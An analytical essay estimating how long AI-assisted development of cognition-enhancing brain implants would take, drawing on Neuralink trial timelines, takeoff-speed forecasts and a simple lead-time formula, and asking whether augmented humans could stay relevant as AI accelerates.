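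None of these experiments included healthy people, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over to them. Epilepsy often damages the hippocampus, so a stimulator may be making up for a fault that a healthy brain doesn't have. Roeder and colleagues found that nearly all the improvements occurred in patients with impaired memory, as one would expect if the device only restores lost function. Ezzyat's method is similarly limited because it helps when the brain is doing badly, so at most it could bring a person's worst moments up to the level of their good ones.

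The tests also measured only how well patients remembered pictures or lists of words for minutes or hours, not whether they reasoned better, learned a subject faster or could follow a more complicated argument. A better memory would help a scientist somewhat, but people can already look things up. Doctors usually removed the electrodes once they had found the source of the seizures, so the experiments can't show whether the benefit would last or whether the brain would adapt to the stimulation.

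No doubling time exists for cognition because no implant has yet been shown to make a healthy person more intelligent. The cursor series began in 2004 with a man who could use his implant to do something useful that he couldn't do without it.

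## Estimates of how far AI could shorten work on augmentation

There are no past gains in intelligence to extrapolate from, so a forecast has to start from how long one attempt at augmentation would take, how many attempts designers would need, and how much of that time AI could save.

### What designers learn only after surgery

Designers improve implants by putting a new version into people, waiting to see how it behaves in living tissue, and using what they learn in the next version. Neuralink's first two patients show why the waiting is hard to avoid.

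About a month after Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant in January 2024, he began to lose control of his computer cursor because the implant's threads were pulling out of his brain. A chart in Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his best daily score falling from about 8 bits per second to about 2. The company made its recording software more sensitive to groups of neurons, improved the decoder and changed the user interface. By early May, his score was back to about 8.

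Better software made up for the lost threads, but it couldn't stop the next patient's threads from moving. Company documents described in Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* included a suggestion to insert the threads deeper. Neuralink's changes for the second patient, Alex, included reducing how much the brain moved during surgery and narrowing the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Alex had surgery by early August, about six months after Arbaugh. In a *PRIME Study Progress Update* published the month after the operation, Neuralink reported that none of Alex's threads had pulled out.

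The software fix took weeks, while the surgical fix took half a year and required a second volunteer. Neuralink made several changes at once, so it couldn't tell from one patient which had worked.

Popular Science's *Neuralink seeks its next brain implant volunteer* cites a Reuters report that Neuralink had known of similar trouble for years but thought the risk too low to justify a redesign. An AI that weighed the early evidence better might have avoided the problem and saved Neuralink a round. But somebody would still have had to live with the new design to confirm the AI's prediction.

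### One round, step by step

| Step | Can AI shorten it? | Can it run in parallel? | What must it wait for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes, greatly | Yes, many designs at once | Lessons from the last version |
| Manufacture | Partly, but factories take time to build | Yes, with enough equipment | A design |
| Animal testing | Planning and analysis, but not the tissue's reaction | Yes, with more animals | A working device |
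| Surgery | There is little to gain, since Arbaugh went home the next day | Yes, with more surgeons and robots | Animal results and permission |
| Healing and learning | Calibration and training, but hardly healing | Yes, with more patients | Surgery |
| Follow-up | Very little, since the purpose is to see what time does | Yes, with more patients | Surgery |

Operations can already run in parallel. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that one British hospital gave implants to seven people between October and December 2025. Having more patients makes the results of a round more reliable and can reveal rarer problems, but following a thousand people for one year can't show what happens in the second year.

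Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs a rival, Science Corporation, told Scientific American that American companies take years to design and build manufacturing facilities that foreign competitors increasingly finish in months. He also complained, in Nuwer (2026), *Max Hodak*, that several years pass between clear evidence that a treatment is worth trying and its first use in a patient. He has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but governments and companies could reduce both kinds of delay.

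Neuralink's own dates give a rough idea of how long the steps take:

| Date | Event | Time since the last event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Musk and others found the company | |
| August 2020 | Neuralink shows its implant working in a pig | about 4 years |
| February 2021 | News reports describe a monkey with an implant | 6 months |
| Early 2022 | The FDA rejects a request to begin human trials | about 1 year |
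| May 2023 | The FDA gives permission | over 1 year |
| January 2024 | First human implant | 8 months |
| November 2026 | The FDA allows a pivotal trial | 34 months |
| Late 2028 at the earliest | First participants in that trial complete 24 months | about 2 years |

The animal dates come from Becker's Spine's *Neuralink human trials on the horizon*, and Fortune (2023) reported the first permission. According to a Reuters report in Gulf News, the FDA listed dozens of issues for Neuralink to resolve when it rejected the earlier request. The implant's lithium battery was among the agency's main concerns. Silverman notes that Neuralink has not said how long the pivotal trial will run, but AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives the planned follow-up as 24 months. Even a successful trial would not automatically give Neuralink the right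 to sell the device.

AI could probably have shortened the first four years the most, because Neuralink spent them largely on designing and building. It could also have helped engineers resolve the FDA's concerns sooner. It could have shortened the last two years the least. The 34 months before them are harder to judge, because Neuralink spent some of that time learning from patients and some finding and preparing them, and calendar dates don't show how much of the waiting was necessary.

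The stages also overlap. Tundra Space's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE*, a copy of the public record for Neuralink's first trial, lists January 2031 as the completion date, seven years after the start. The record for *GB-PRIME*, the British trial, lists February 2031. The FDA let Neuralink move on to a pivotal trial more than four years before either trial was due to end. Designers need only part of the follow-up before they start the next round.

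People who build implants have tended to underestimate these times. In July 2019 Musk was aiming for permission to start human trials by the end of 2020, about 17 months later, according to The Star's *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* (2023). Neuralink got permission after 46 months.

### A formula for the lead time

A simple formula separates the two kinds of time:

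lead time = F + C/s

The lead time is F + C/s, where F is the time that AI cannot shorten, C is the time that it can, and s is how many times faster AI makes the work that it can shorten. Suppose, for illustration, that work on a cognition-raising implant would take human engineers 15 years, and that AI cannot shorten 4 of them. If AI makes the other 11 years of work go ten times faster, the lead time is 4 + 11/10 = 5.1 years.

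| Speed-up (s) | Lead time in years |
|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 15.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 |

No speed-up brings the lead time below F, which is four years. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves one year, the same as cutting F from four years to three. Once AI is working ten times faster than people, the main way to get the implant sooner is to reduce F.

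F depends on the number of rounds. Suppose the 15 years consist of two rounds, each with 2 fixed years and 5.5 that AI can shorten. For n rounds,

lead time = n × (2 + 5.5/s)

With a tenfold speed-up, each round takes 2.55 years, so two rounds take 5.1 years, as before, and four take 10.2. An AI that got the design right the first time would save more time than one that only worked faster. The published estimates differ mainly on whether AI could do that for an organ as poorly understood as the brain.

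### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known optimistic estimate is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He expects AI to produce in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that people would have made in 50 to 100. He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and could direct experiments in real laboratories. Takeoff could begin before such a system exists, since an AI might be able to do AI research alone before it was that good at biology.

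Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of biology's progress. Most are new tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. He argues that talent limits the pace of these discoveries more than slow experiments do. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

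He limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because experiments and hardware take time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This amounts to a large s with an F of at least a few years. AI may eventually produce an enormous amount of progress, but the first of it may not come very soon, and that delay matters more than the total to someone waiting for a single device.

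Amodei, who once built probes for recording small groups of neurons, applies the same estimate to neuroscience. He lists finer tools for measuring and stimulating neurons among the ways AI could advance the field, and thinks it will probably be possible to improve a wide range of cognitive functions. He doesn't say how large the improvement would be or whether it would come from implants, drugs or something else. He thinks whole brain emulation (running a copy of a particular brain on a computer) will probably take longer than ten years even with powerful AI.

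Amodei's evidence fits scientific discoveries better than it fits implants. A clever biologist can sometimes find a new use for something already known, as happened with CRISPR. An implant needs new hardware and animal experiments, both of which he gives as reasons why progress can't go 100 times faster. His essay also describes a world in which everything goes right, which he calls the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks (Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*). An AI company in a race might not spend much of its computing power on brain implants.

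### Less optimistic estimates

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares many ways of making people far more intelligent. It includes a table of estimates but repeatedly calls the numbers made up, so the reasoning is more useful than the figures. The goal is to have many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average, a level that fewer than one person in a hundred billion would reach by chance.

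The author doesn't expect ordinary brain-computer interfaces to help much, because programmers don't know how to turn brain signals into something that helps the brain think. AI might learn to do this, but it would need data from people who already had implants. The author is more hopeful about using electronics to connect parts of the brain that have few natural links. Long-range nerve fibres and their insulation fill about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such connections matter for intelligence. Wires could carry the same signals faster and in less space.

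Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and the author thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. Going from the 1,024 electrodes in Arbaugh's implant to a million takes about ten doublings. At six years per doubling, the rate between the first BrainGate implant and Arbaugh's, that would take about 60 years. At ten times that pace it would take six years, but AI would have to speed up testing as much as engineering.

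Another obstacle is that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each one killed ten, a million electrodes would kill ten million neurons, only about one in 8,000 of the brain's total, but the losses would fall in the areas the implant was supposed to improve. Connecting two people's brains might need a hundredth as many links, so the author thinks it could be feasible soon, though perhaps without much benefit for hard philosophical problems.

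The author prefers choosing or editing the genes of embryos. For this method, F includes a childhood, which no amount of intelligence in the laboratory would shorten. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid that wait, but many genes that affect intelligence act early in life, and the essay's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. Interfaces can also be used in adults, and if they can raise intelligence at all, they could do so with a shorter F than embryo selection.

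A former neuroscience student gave a gloomier estimate in an online discussion of human enhancement. The student had begun a PhD hoping to develop brain interfaces and genetic enhancement, and at first expected substantial results in 15 to 30 years. After a few years in the field, the student raised the estimate to 50 to 75 years, partly because academic institutions hindered research meant to raise people above normal rather than cure disease. Another participant thought that even a method already proven in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it.

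These are estimates for human researchers. Dividing 50 to 75 years by Amodei's factor of ten gives 5 to 7.5 years. If 4 of the original years are fixed and AI speeds up only the rest, the result is

4 + 46/10 = 8.6 years, up to 4 + 71/10 = 11.1 years

The shorter figures may be fairer, because Amodei already allowed for slow experiments in choosing a factor of ten. But both calculations combine one person's guess with another's. They also assume that a tenfold speed-up in research would apply to the institutional obstacles, which might instead disappear quickly in an emergency or remain in place.

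### How optimists could be right

Simulation could remove some rounds of testing. Amodei suggests that AI may develop cell models, animal models or simulations that predict human results more accurately, so that fewer trials fail. For an implant, a good simulation might show how heat spreads, how threads move when the brain shifts, or which coating causes less scarring.

Someone must first collect the data for such a simulation. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical, and that scientists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that an experiment was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket, a part that a simulation would probably have left out.

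A simulation that could show whether an implant improves reasoning would be even harder to build. It would have to reason roughly as a person does, which is close to whole brain emulation, and Amodei places that outside his ten-year forecast. Simulation therefore looks more useful for making implants safe and durable than for finding which ones make people smarter.

Running many trials at once could replace some of the sequential ones. If designers face three yes-or-no choices about an implant, testing them one after another takes three rounds, but eight groups of volunteers could test every combination in one round. Neuralink could in principle have compared deeper threads, a smaller gap and less brain movement this way. The method works only for choices that designers already know they face, and it needs many volunteers. About 1,000 people reportedly applied for Neuralink's first trial,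 but fewer than a tenth qualified. An enhancement trial could accept healthy people, which would make the pool much larger if enough were willing.

Regulators could also move faster. Amodei points out that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and argues that two months would have been enough. He thinks trials are slow largely because most treatments have small effects, which take large studies to measure. An implant that made people obviously more intelligent might need only a few dozen volunteers to prove that it worked.

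Proving that the implant lasted would take longer, but people might not wait for that. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reported that European regulators cleared Science Corporation's retinal implant for sale in July 2026. The company did not announce its three-year results until October. According to BCI, Decoded (2026), in *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*, 38 people received the implant in the trial, and 14 of the 18 whose vision could be assessed after three years had improved by at least 15 letters on an eye chart. The implant did not necessarily fail in the other 20, according to the newsletter. Still, the missing results show that even a three-year wait may leave important questions open.

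Part of F therefore depends on how much risk people choose to accept. A government that believed it had only a few years might let volunteers use an implant after six months of testing and replace any that failed. The threads in Arbaugh's implant moved within about a month, so a short trial would catch some serious faults. It would miss slow ones, such as scarring that builds up over years, and a fault discovered late would affect everyone who had the implant.

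The last possibility is to do most of the iteration in software. In the trials in paralysed people, new decoders greatly improved performance without new electrodes. If someone already had an implant that could record from and stimulate the right parts of the brain, an AI could try a new pattern of stimulation every day, or every few minutes, and keep the ones that helped, without further surgery. The person's brain would still need time to adapt, and short tests might miss a benefit that appears only after months of practice.

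No such implant exists, and Arbaugh's electrodes are all in the motor cortex. Other companies are also at an early stage. Paradromics (2026) announced the first operation in its feasibility study in June. But engineers can start on the hardware before AI takes over the research. If people had suitable implants by then, they would already have got through much of F.

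## Calculating how long a takeoff would have to be

An implant project might take people 15 years. If AI did 11 years' worth of that work ten times faster but couldn't shorten the other four, the project could take about five years. It would then finish in time in some takeoffs and far too late in others. Forecasts of takeoff's length range from minutes to centuries, but forecasters disagree less than this range suggests, because they define the start and end of takeoff differently.

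### Takeoff models from before 2026

Nick Bostrom defines a takeoff as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. AI Impacts lists the three speeds in his book *Superintelligence*: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A fast takeoff could be over before a hospital had prepared for surgery, while a slow one would leave time for many generations of implants. The moderate category is too broad to be much help, because it includes both a five-year takeoff, which leaves time for an implant that takes two years, and a five-month one, which doesn't.

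In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by the size of the world economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output has recently grown by about 3% a year, and doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

This definition specifies the order of events but not when they start or end. It guarantees at least four years of extraordinary growth before the economy begins doubling every year, and implant developers could use those years. But Christiano expected much of that growth to come from weaker AI, at a time when AI research might still need people. A takeoff could therefore count as slow by his definition and still go from automated AI research to superintelligence in a few months.

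Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it at 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess is that training AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for a fifth of them, though he finds anything from tenfold to 100 million-fold plausible. To estimate how fast developers will cover that distance, he uses

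effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

for the largest training run. Human investment alone raises this by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. The estimate changes as he adds detail:

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
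| Human investment only, with more of the bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of the research | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median result) | 3 years |

Uncertainty shortens the median partly because the distance can't be large if AI that does everything is easy to train. In the simulation, 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate has almost the same median but a wider range, 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and some delays in training and deployment.

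Those three years end when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Davidson's best guess was that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected AI to multiply the research effort behind it more than tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this kind of progress as gradual but still fast and terrifying, like skiing down Mount Everest.

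An implant project would have about four years in this model, but for the first three AI could do only part of the work. In AI research, that period may already have begun. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Davidson separately estimated that AI would take a median of five years to go from being able to automate 20% of research on AI software and hardware to being able to automate 100%. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure is the share of work AI did at one company, not the share it could automate everywhere.

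### Forecasts since the METR assessment

Several forecasters shortened their estimates in November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI. Extrapolating from that finding, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive result is superintelligence within a year. She counts that year from November 2026, when people still direct the research.

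She puts the speed-up in researchers' work at about tenfold and expects it to grow as models improve. Suppose AI now makes two years' progress per year, and each further year's worth of progress doubles the pace. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the infinite series adds up to 12 months. If each year's worth raises the pace by only half, the series adds up to 18 months. Without this compounding, the pace stays the same, AI makes two years' progress in the next 12 months, and there is no intelligence explosion.

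METR's comparison of two periods can show that the pace has risen, but it is weak evidence about whether the pace will keep rising. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected. He is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, because that depends on whether AI's improvements to itself are large enough to sustain the loop without more chips. An earlier start to takeoff would leave less time to prepare implants, and a shorter takeoff would leave less time to finish them.

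The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach two milestones, which are close to the start and end of takeoff. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

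If SAR and TED-AI both arrive in 2027, less than a year separates them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also defines a later milestone, superintelligence, as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so takeoff could last somewhat longer than that.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
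| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much extra speed each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they all reflect the same recent burst of progress, much of it at one company. February 2027 is the least secure date because the filter keeps only runs that the forecasters had thought unlikely. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the acceleration that METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

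The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when AI would be good enough at coding for a leading company to prefer losing its human software engineers to losing its AI. Two of the three gave median dates of 2029 or later. By November, all of the group's forecasters expected the harder milestone, SAR, in 2027. Forecasts that moved years earlier in three months could move later again. The August update also began simulating the training runs needed to put new software into use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

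Christiano's timelines are now much shorter than his 2018 definition might suggest. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development doesn't slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying it is urgent to learn whether AI that could overthrow the government is "three months or six months or 12 months away". World output has not come close to growing by 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and the economy soon doubled in a year, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling that defines his slow takeoff.

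Others are less sure of the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He thinks automated research will then make so much progress in one year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

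The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects takeoff to start later. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A late start would give implant developers more time even if takeoff itself were short, because a 15-year project that began in 2026 would finish in 2041 without any help from AI.

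| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's moderate takeoff | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Months or years |
| Christiano's slow takeoff (2018) | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling | At least 4 years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can automate 100% | 3 years (range 0.3 to 20) |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under a year |
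| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year if acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Under a year if both happen in 2027 |
| Christiano (2026) | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | One-in-three chance of a year or less |

Most of the long takeoffs in this table include years when people still do much of the work. If takeoff is measured from the point when AI research is fully automated, the recent forecasts make a takeoff of under a year a serious possibility, though none of them shows that a longer one is unlikely.

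### Arriving before takeoff ends

An implant can matter during takeoff only if its lead time is shorter than the takeoff. The table assumes that AI-led work on the implant begins on the first day.

| Length of takeoff | Lead time of 2 years | Lead time of 5 years | Lead time of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1¾ years late | 4¾ years late | 14¾ years late |
| 1 year | 1 year late | 4 years late | 14 years late |
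| 5 years | In time, with 3 years left | Arrives as takeoff ends | 10 years late |
| 20 years | In time, with 18 years left | In time, with 15 years left | In time, with 5 years left |

A 15-year lead time means AI doesn't help at all, and a tenfold speed-up reduces it to about five years in the example at the start. To get down to two years, developers would also have to shorten the four years that AI can't speed up, perhaps by starting with hardware that patients already use and accepting a much shorter period of testing. Even two years would be too slow for the takeoffs of a year or less that Cotra and Christiano consider possible.

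The lead time ends when enough people have the implant to matter. A few volunteers might have it earlier, but they would be using a device that nobody had tested for long, and they would need to hold unusually important positions to make a difference.

Work done beforehand can make up for a short takeoff, but some kinds of work help far more than others. In the 15-year example, a year of design work saves only about five weeks, because AI could do it ten times faster, whereas a year spent finding out how an implant behaves in living tissue saves the whole year. To be ready within a one-year takeoff, people would have to start it with all four of the years that AI can't shorten already complete, plus a little over one of the other 11.

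They could do this only if the final device kept most of the hardware they had tested. If AI's first discovery was that the electrodes needed to go somewhere else, much of the testing would have to start again. A device that has electrodes in many parts of the brain and can stimulate as well as record is therefore better preparation for a short takeoff than one built around a single theory of how to raise intelligence.

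### How long the gap stays tolerable

An implant that arrives in time could still become irrelevant soon afterwards. Let R be the ratio of AI's capability to an augmented person's on the day the implant arrives, and K the ratio at which people stop mattering. If AI's capability grows at a continuous rate a and augmented people's at a rate h, then after t years the ratio is

R × e^((a − h)t)

Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the time people have left:

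t = ln(K/R) / (a − h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If h is as large as a, the gap never grows and the formula doesn't apply.

There is no agreed unit of capability, so effective compute is used as a rough stand-in. AI's effective compute has recently grown about tenfold in an average year, so *a* is ln 10, or about 2.3. For people, one can imagine an implant that helps as much as doubling the brain's effective compute, though nobody knows how to measure that.

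This calculation assumes that K is 1,000, which is three average years of progress, or about the distance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. An augmented person that far behind an AI would probably add little to its work, so 1,000 may be a generous limit. The calculation also assumes that R is 1, meaning that the implant brings people level with the best AI on the day it arrives.

If people don't improve after that and AI keeps growing tenfold a year, then

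t = ln 1,000 / ln 10 = 3 years

If augmented people double in capability every five years, h is 0.14 and t rises to 3.2 years. The further improvements to the implant, which would need surgery and testing, gain people about ten weeks.

Faster AI progress shortens the time in proportion. The table assumes that humans don't improve any further, and it adds two other values of K. A K of 2 is for someone who wants to stay roughly equal to AI, and a K of a million is for someone who thinks people would matter even when they were very far behind.

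| AI progress per year, in average recent years | K = 2 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| 2 | about 8 weeks | 1½ years | 3 years |
| 3 | about 5 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 | about 11 days | about 4 months | about 7 months |

METR estimates that Anthropic currently makes two years' progress per year on well-specified tasks. Forethought's simulation reached at least three years' progress per year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten in about 20%.

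Setting R to 1 makes these figures very favourable to people, because AI keeps improving before the implant arrives. Suppose AI and people are equally capable when takeoff begins, and the implant arrives two years later. If AI's capability grows tenfold a year, it will by then be 100 times that of an ordinary person, so the implant would have to raise people's capability 100-fold to bring them level. If the implant only doubles their capability, R is 50 and t is 1.3 years. Without the implant, R would be 100 and people would have one year left, so doubling their capability adds less than four months.

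Those four months are the time AI takes to double in capability. The delay equals one doubling time at any speed, because when people double in capability, AI needs one more doubling to restore its lead. A tenfold improvement in people would add the time AI takes to grow tenfold.

This gives a simple way to combine the two conditions. Suppose takeoff ends when AI is 1,000 times ahead of ordinary people, and AI continues to grow at the same average rate for a while afterwards. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so an implant that doubles people's capability lets them matter for an extra tenth of the takeoff's length:

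| Length of takeoff | Extra time from doubling people's capability | Latest useful arrival after takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 days | about 3.3 months |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | about 13 months |
| 5 years | 6 months | 5½ years |
| 20 years | 2 years | 22 years |

An implant with a five-year lead time, which arrives just as a five-year takeoff ends, would therefore be useful for about six months. In a one-year takeoff, the same implant would arrive four years late, and five extra weeks would not make it useful.

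### Shulman's "few weeks or months"

Carl Shulman, whom Davidson credits with many of the core ideas in his takeoff model, had given a similar answer in March 2023. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (Shulman, 2023), he wrote that the available ways of enhancing people would not let them keep up with AI for more than "a few weeks or months". He gave no calculation, but reasoned that AI research would keep improving AI while human brains stayed much the same, until a combination of human and AI was in effect just an AI system.

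His estimate is much shorter than the three years in the first calculation, mainly because it is harder for augmented humans to keep up with AI than to matter. With K at 2, the formula gives about four months at the average recent pace and five weeks at three times that pace, matching his estimate. With K at 1,000 and R at 1, it gives a few months only if AI makes around ten years' progress per year, and three weeks only if AI makes about 50.

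### Which assumptions matter most

The speed of AI progress matters most because faster progress shortens both takeoff and the time people have left once the implant arrives. If AI goes from making one year's progress per year to making ten, t falls from three years to about four months. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen both, and could give people far more time than doubling their capability would.

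The time that AI can't shorten matters most for human augmentation. In the 15-year example, that time is four years, so the implant arrives too late for any shorter takeoff unless people have done some of the slow work beforehand.

Choosing K means judging when people stop mattering, but even raising it from 1,000 to a million only doubles t. The choice could matter more if AI software reached its limits early. Forethought's lowest ceiling is a million times the starting level, so with chips held fixed, AI might never get much further ahead than that.

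The formula uses average growth rates, but when growth happens also matters. If most of the progress in a five-year takeoff came in the last year, an implant that arrived after two years would be useful for much of the remaining time. If AI jumped ahead at the start and then slowed, the same implant would arrive after people had already fallen far behind.

Further improvement in augmented people makes little difference unless it is nearly as fast as AI's. If AI improves at its average recent pace, augmented people would have to improve about threefold every year to double t from three years to six. By comparison, the record for controlling a cursor with an implant has doubled about every three years.

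For a merged human, only the brain's contribution should count towards h, because a rival AI gets the same gains from better software without the human. Whole brain emulation could change that, because an emulated person would run on computers and could benefit from faster ones. Shulman thinks advanced AI could develop emulation quickly, and that emulation would probably be more powerful than a brain interface. Amodei expects emulation to take more than ten years even with powerful AI, which would be too late for a five-year takeoff.

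## Arguments that augmented humans could matter without keeping pace

If Carl Shulman is right that enhancement would let people keep up with AI for only a few weeks or months, the case for merging with AI has to rest on something other than keeping up, and many advocates of merging already hope for something else.

### What advocates of merging want

Elon Musk's recent forecasts don't fit his hope that people with implants could keep pace with AI. In July 2026 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). In an interview with The Economist that month, he also doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, according to the forum user SmokingJoe (2026, *Elon Musk on AI*). He compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. An implant that brought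 parity would prevent such a gap, so either Musk doesn't expect parity or he was thinking only of people without implants.

Musk has long warned that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he described this role as a possible success. But the role would not keep humans relevant, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main software is running. Musk still promotes Neuralink's implants. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reports that in June he said they could give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities", though such abilities need not match an AI's.

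OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people and AI would come into conflict if they were two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. This argument is about shared interests, so it doesn't require people to be as clever as the AI. It doesn't require an implant either, since Altman counted a close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging.

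In 2025 Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain interfaces and raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI, an investor, presents the devices in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) as a more natural way to use AI. It expects AI to speed up the neuroscience and engineering behind them, but doesn't promise that users will match AI. If merged humans could keep up, nobody would need to limit how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, but Altman called for such limits in November, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

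Max Hodak of Science Corporation has a different goal for brain interfaces. He thinks they will ultimately help people understand consciousness and build conscious machines, according to All Global News' *Max Hodak's New Venture*, which also reports his view that intelligence can run on brains or on graphics chips. In an interview, *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, he imagines adding a "third hemisphere" to the two that already produce a single experience. iTiger's *After Leaving Neuralink, Max Hodak Is Building Something Even More Extraordinary* describes an early step, a device that adds lab-grown neurons to the brains of mice. Five of nine mice learned to move left or right when it was activated. If Hodak is right that intelligence doesn't depend on having a brain, attaching a brain to an AI may not make the AI more capable, though it could matter to the person.

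In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy comes closest to making parity an explicit goal, treating human superintelligence as a second goal beside AI superintelligence. Other advocates are thinking about competition between people. At the 2026 TED conference, D. Scott Phoenix predicted that everyone would eventually get a brain chip because colleagues who had one would be hard to compete with (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). A chip could give workers that advantage even if it left them far behind the best AI.

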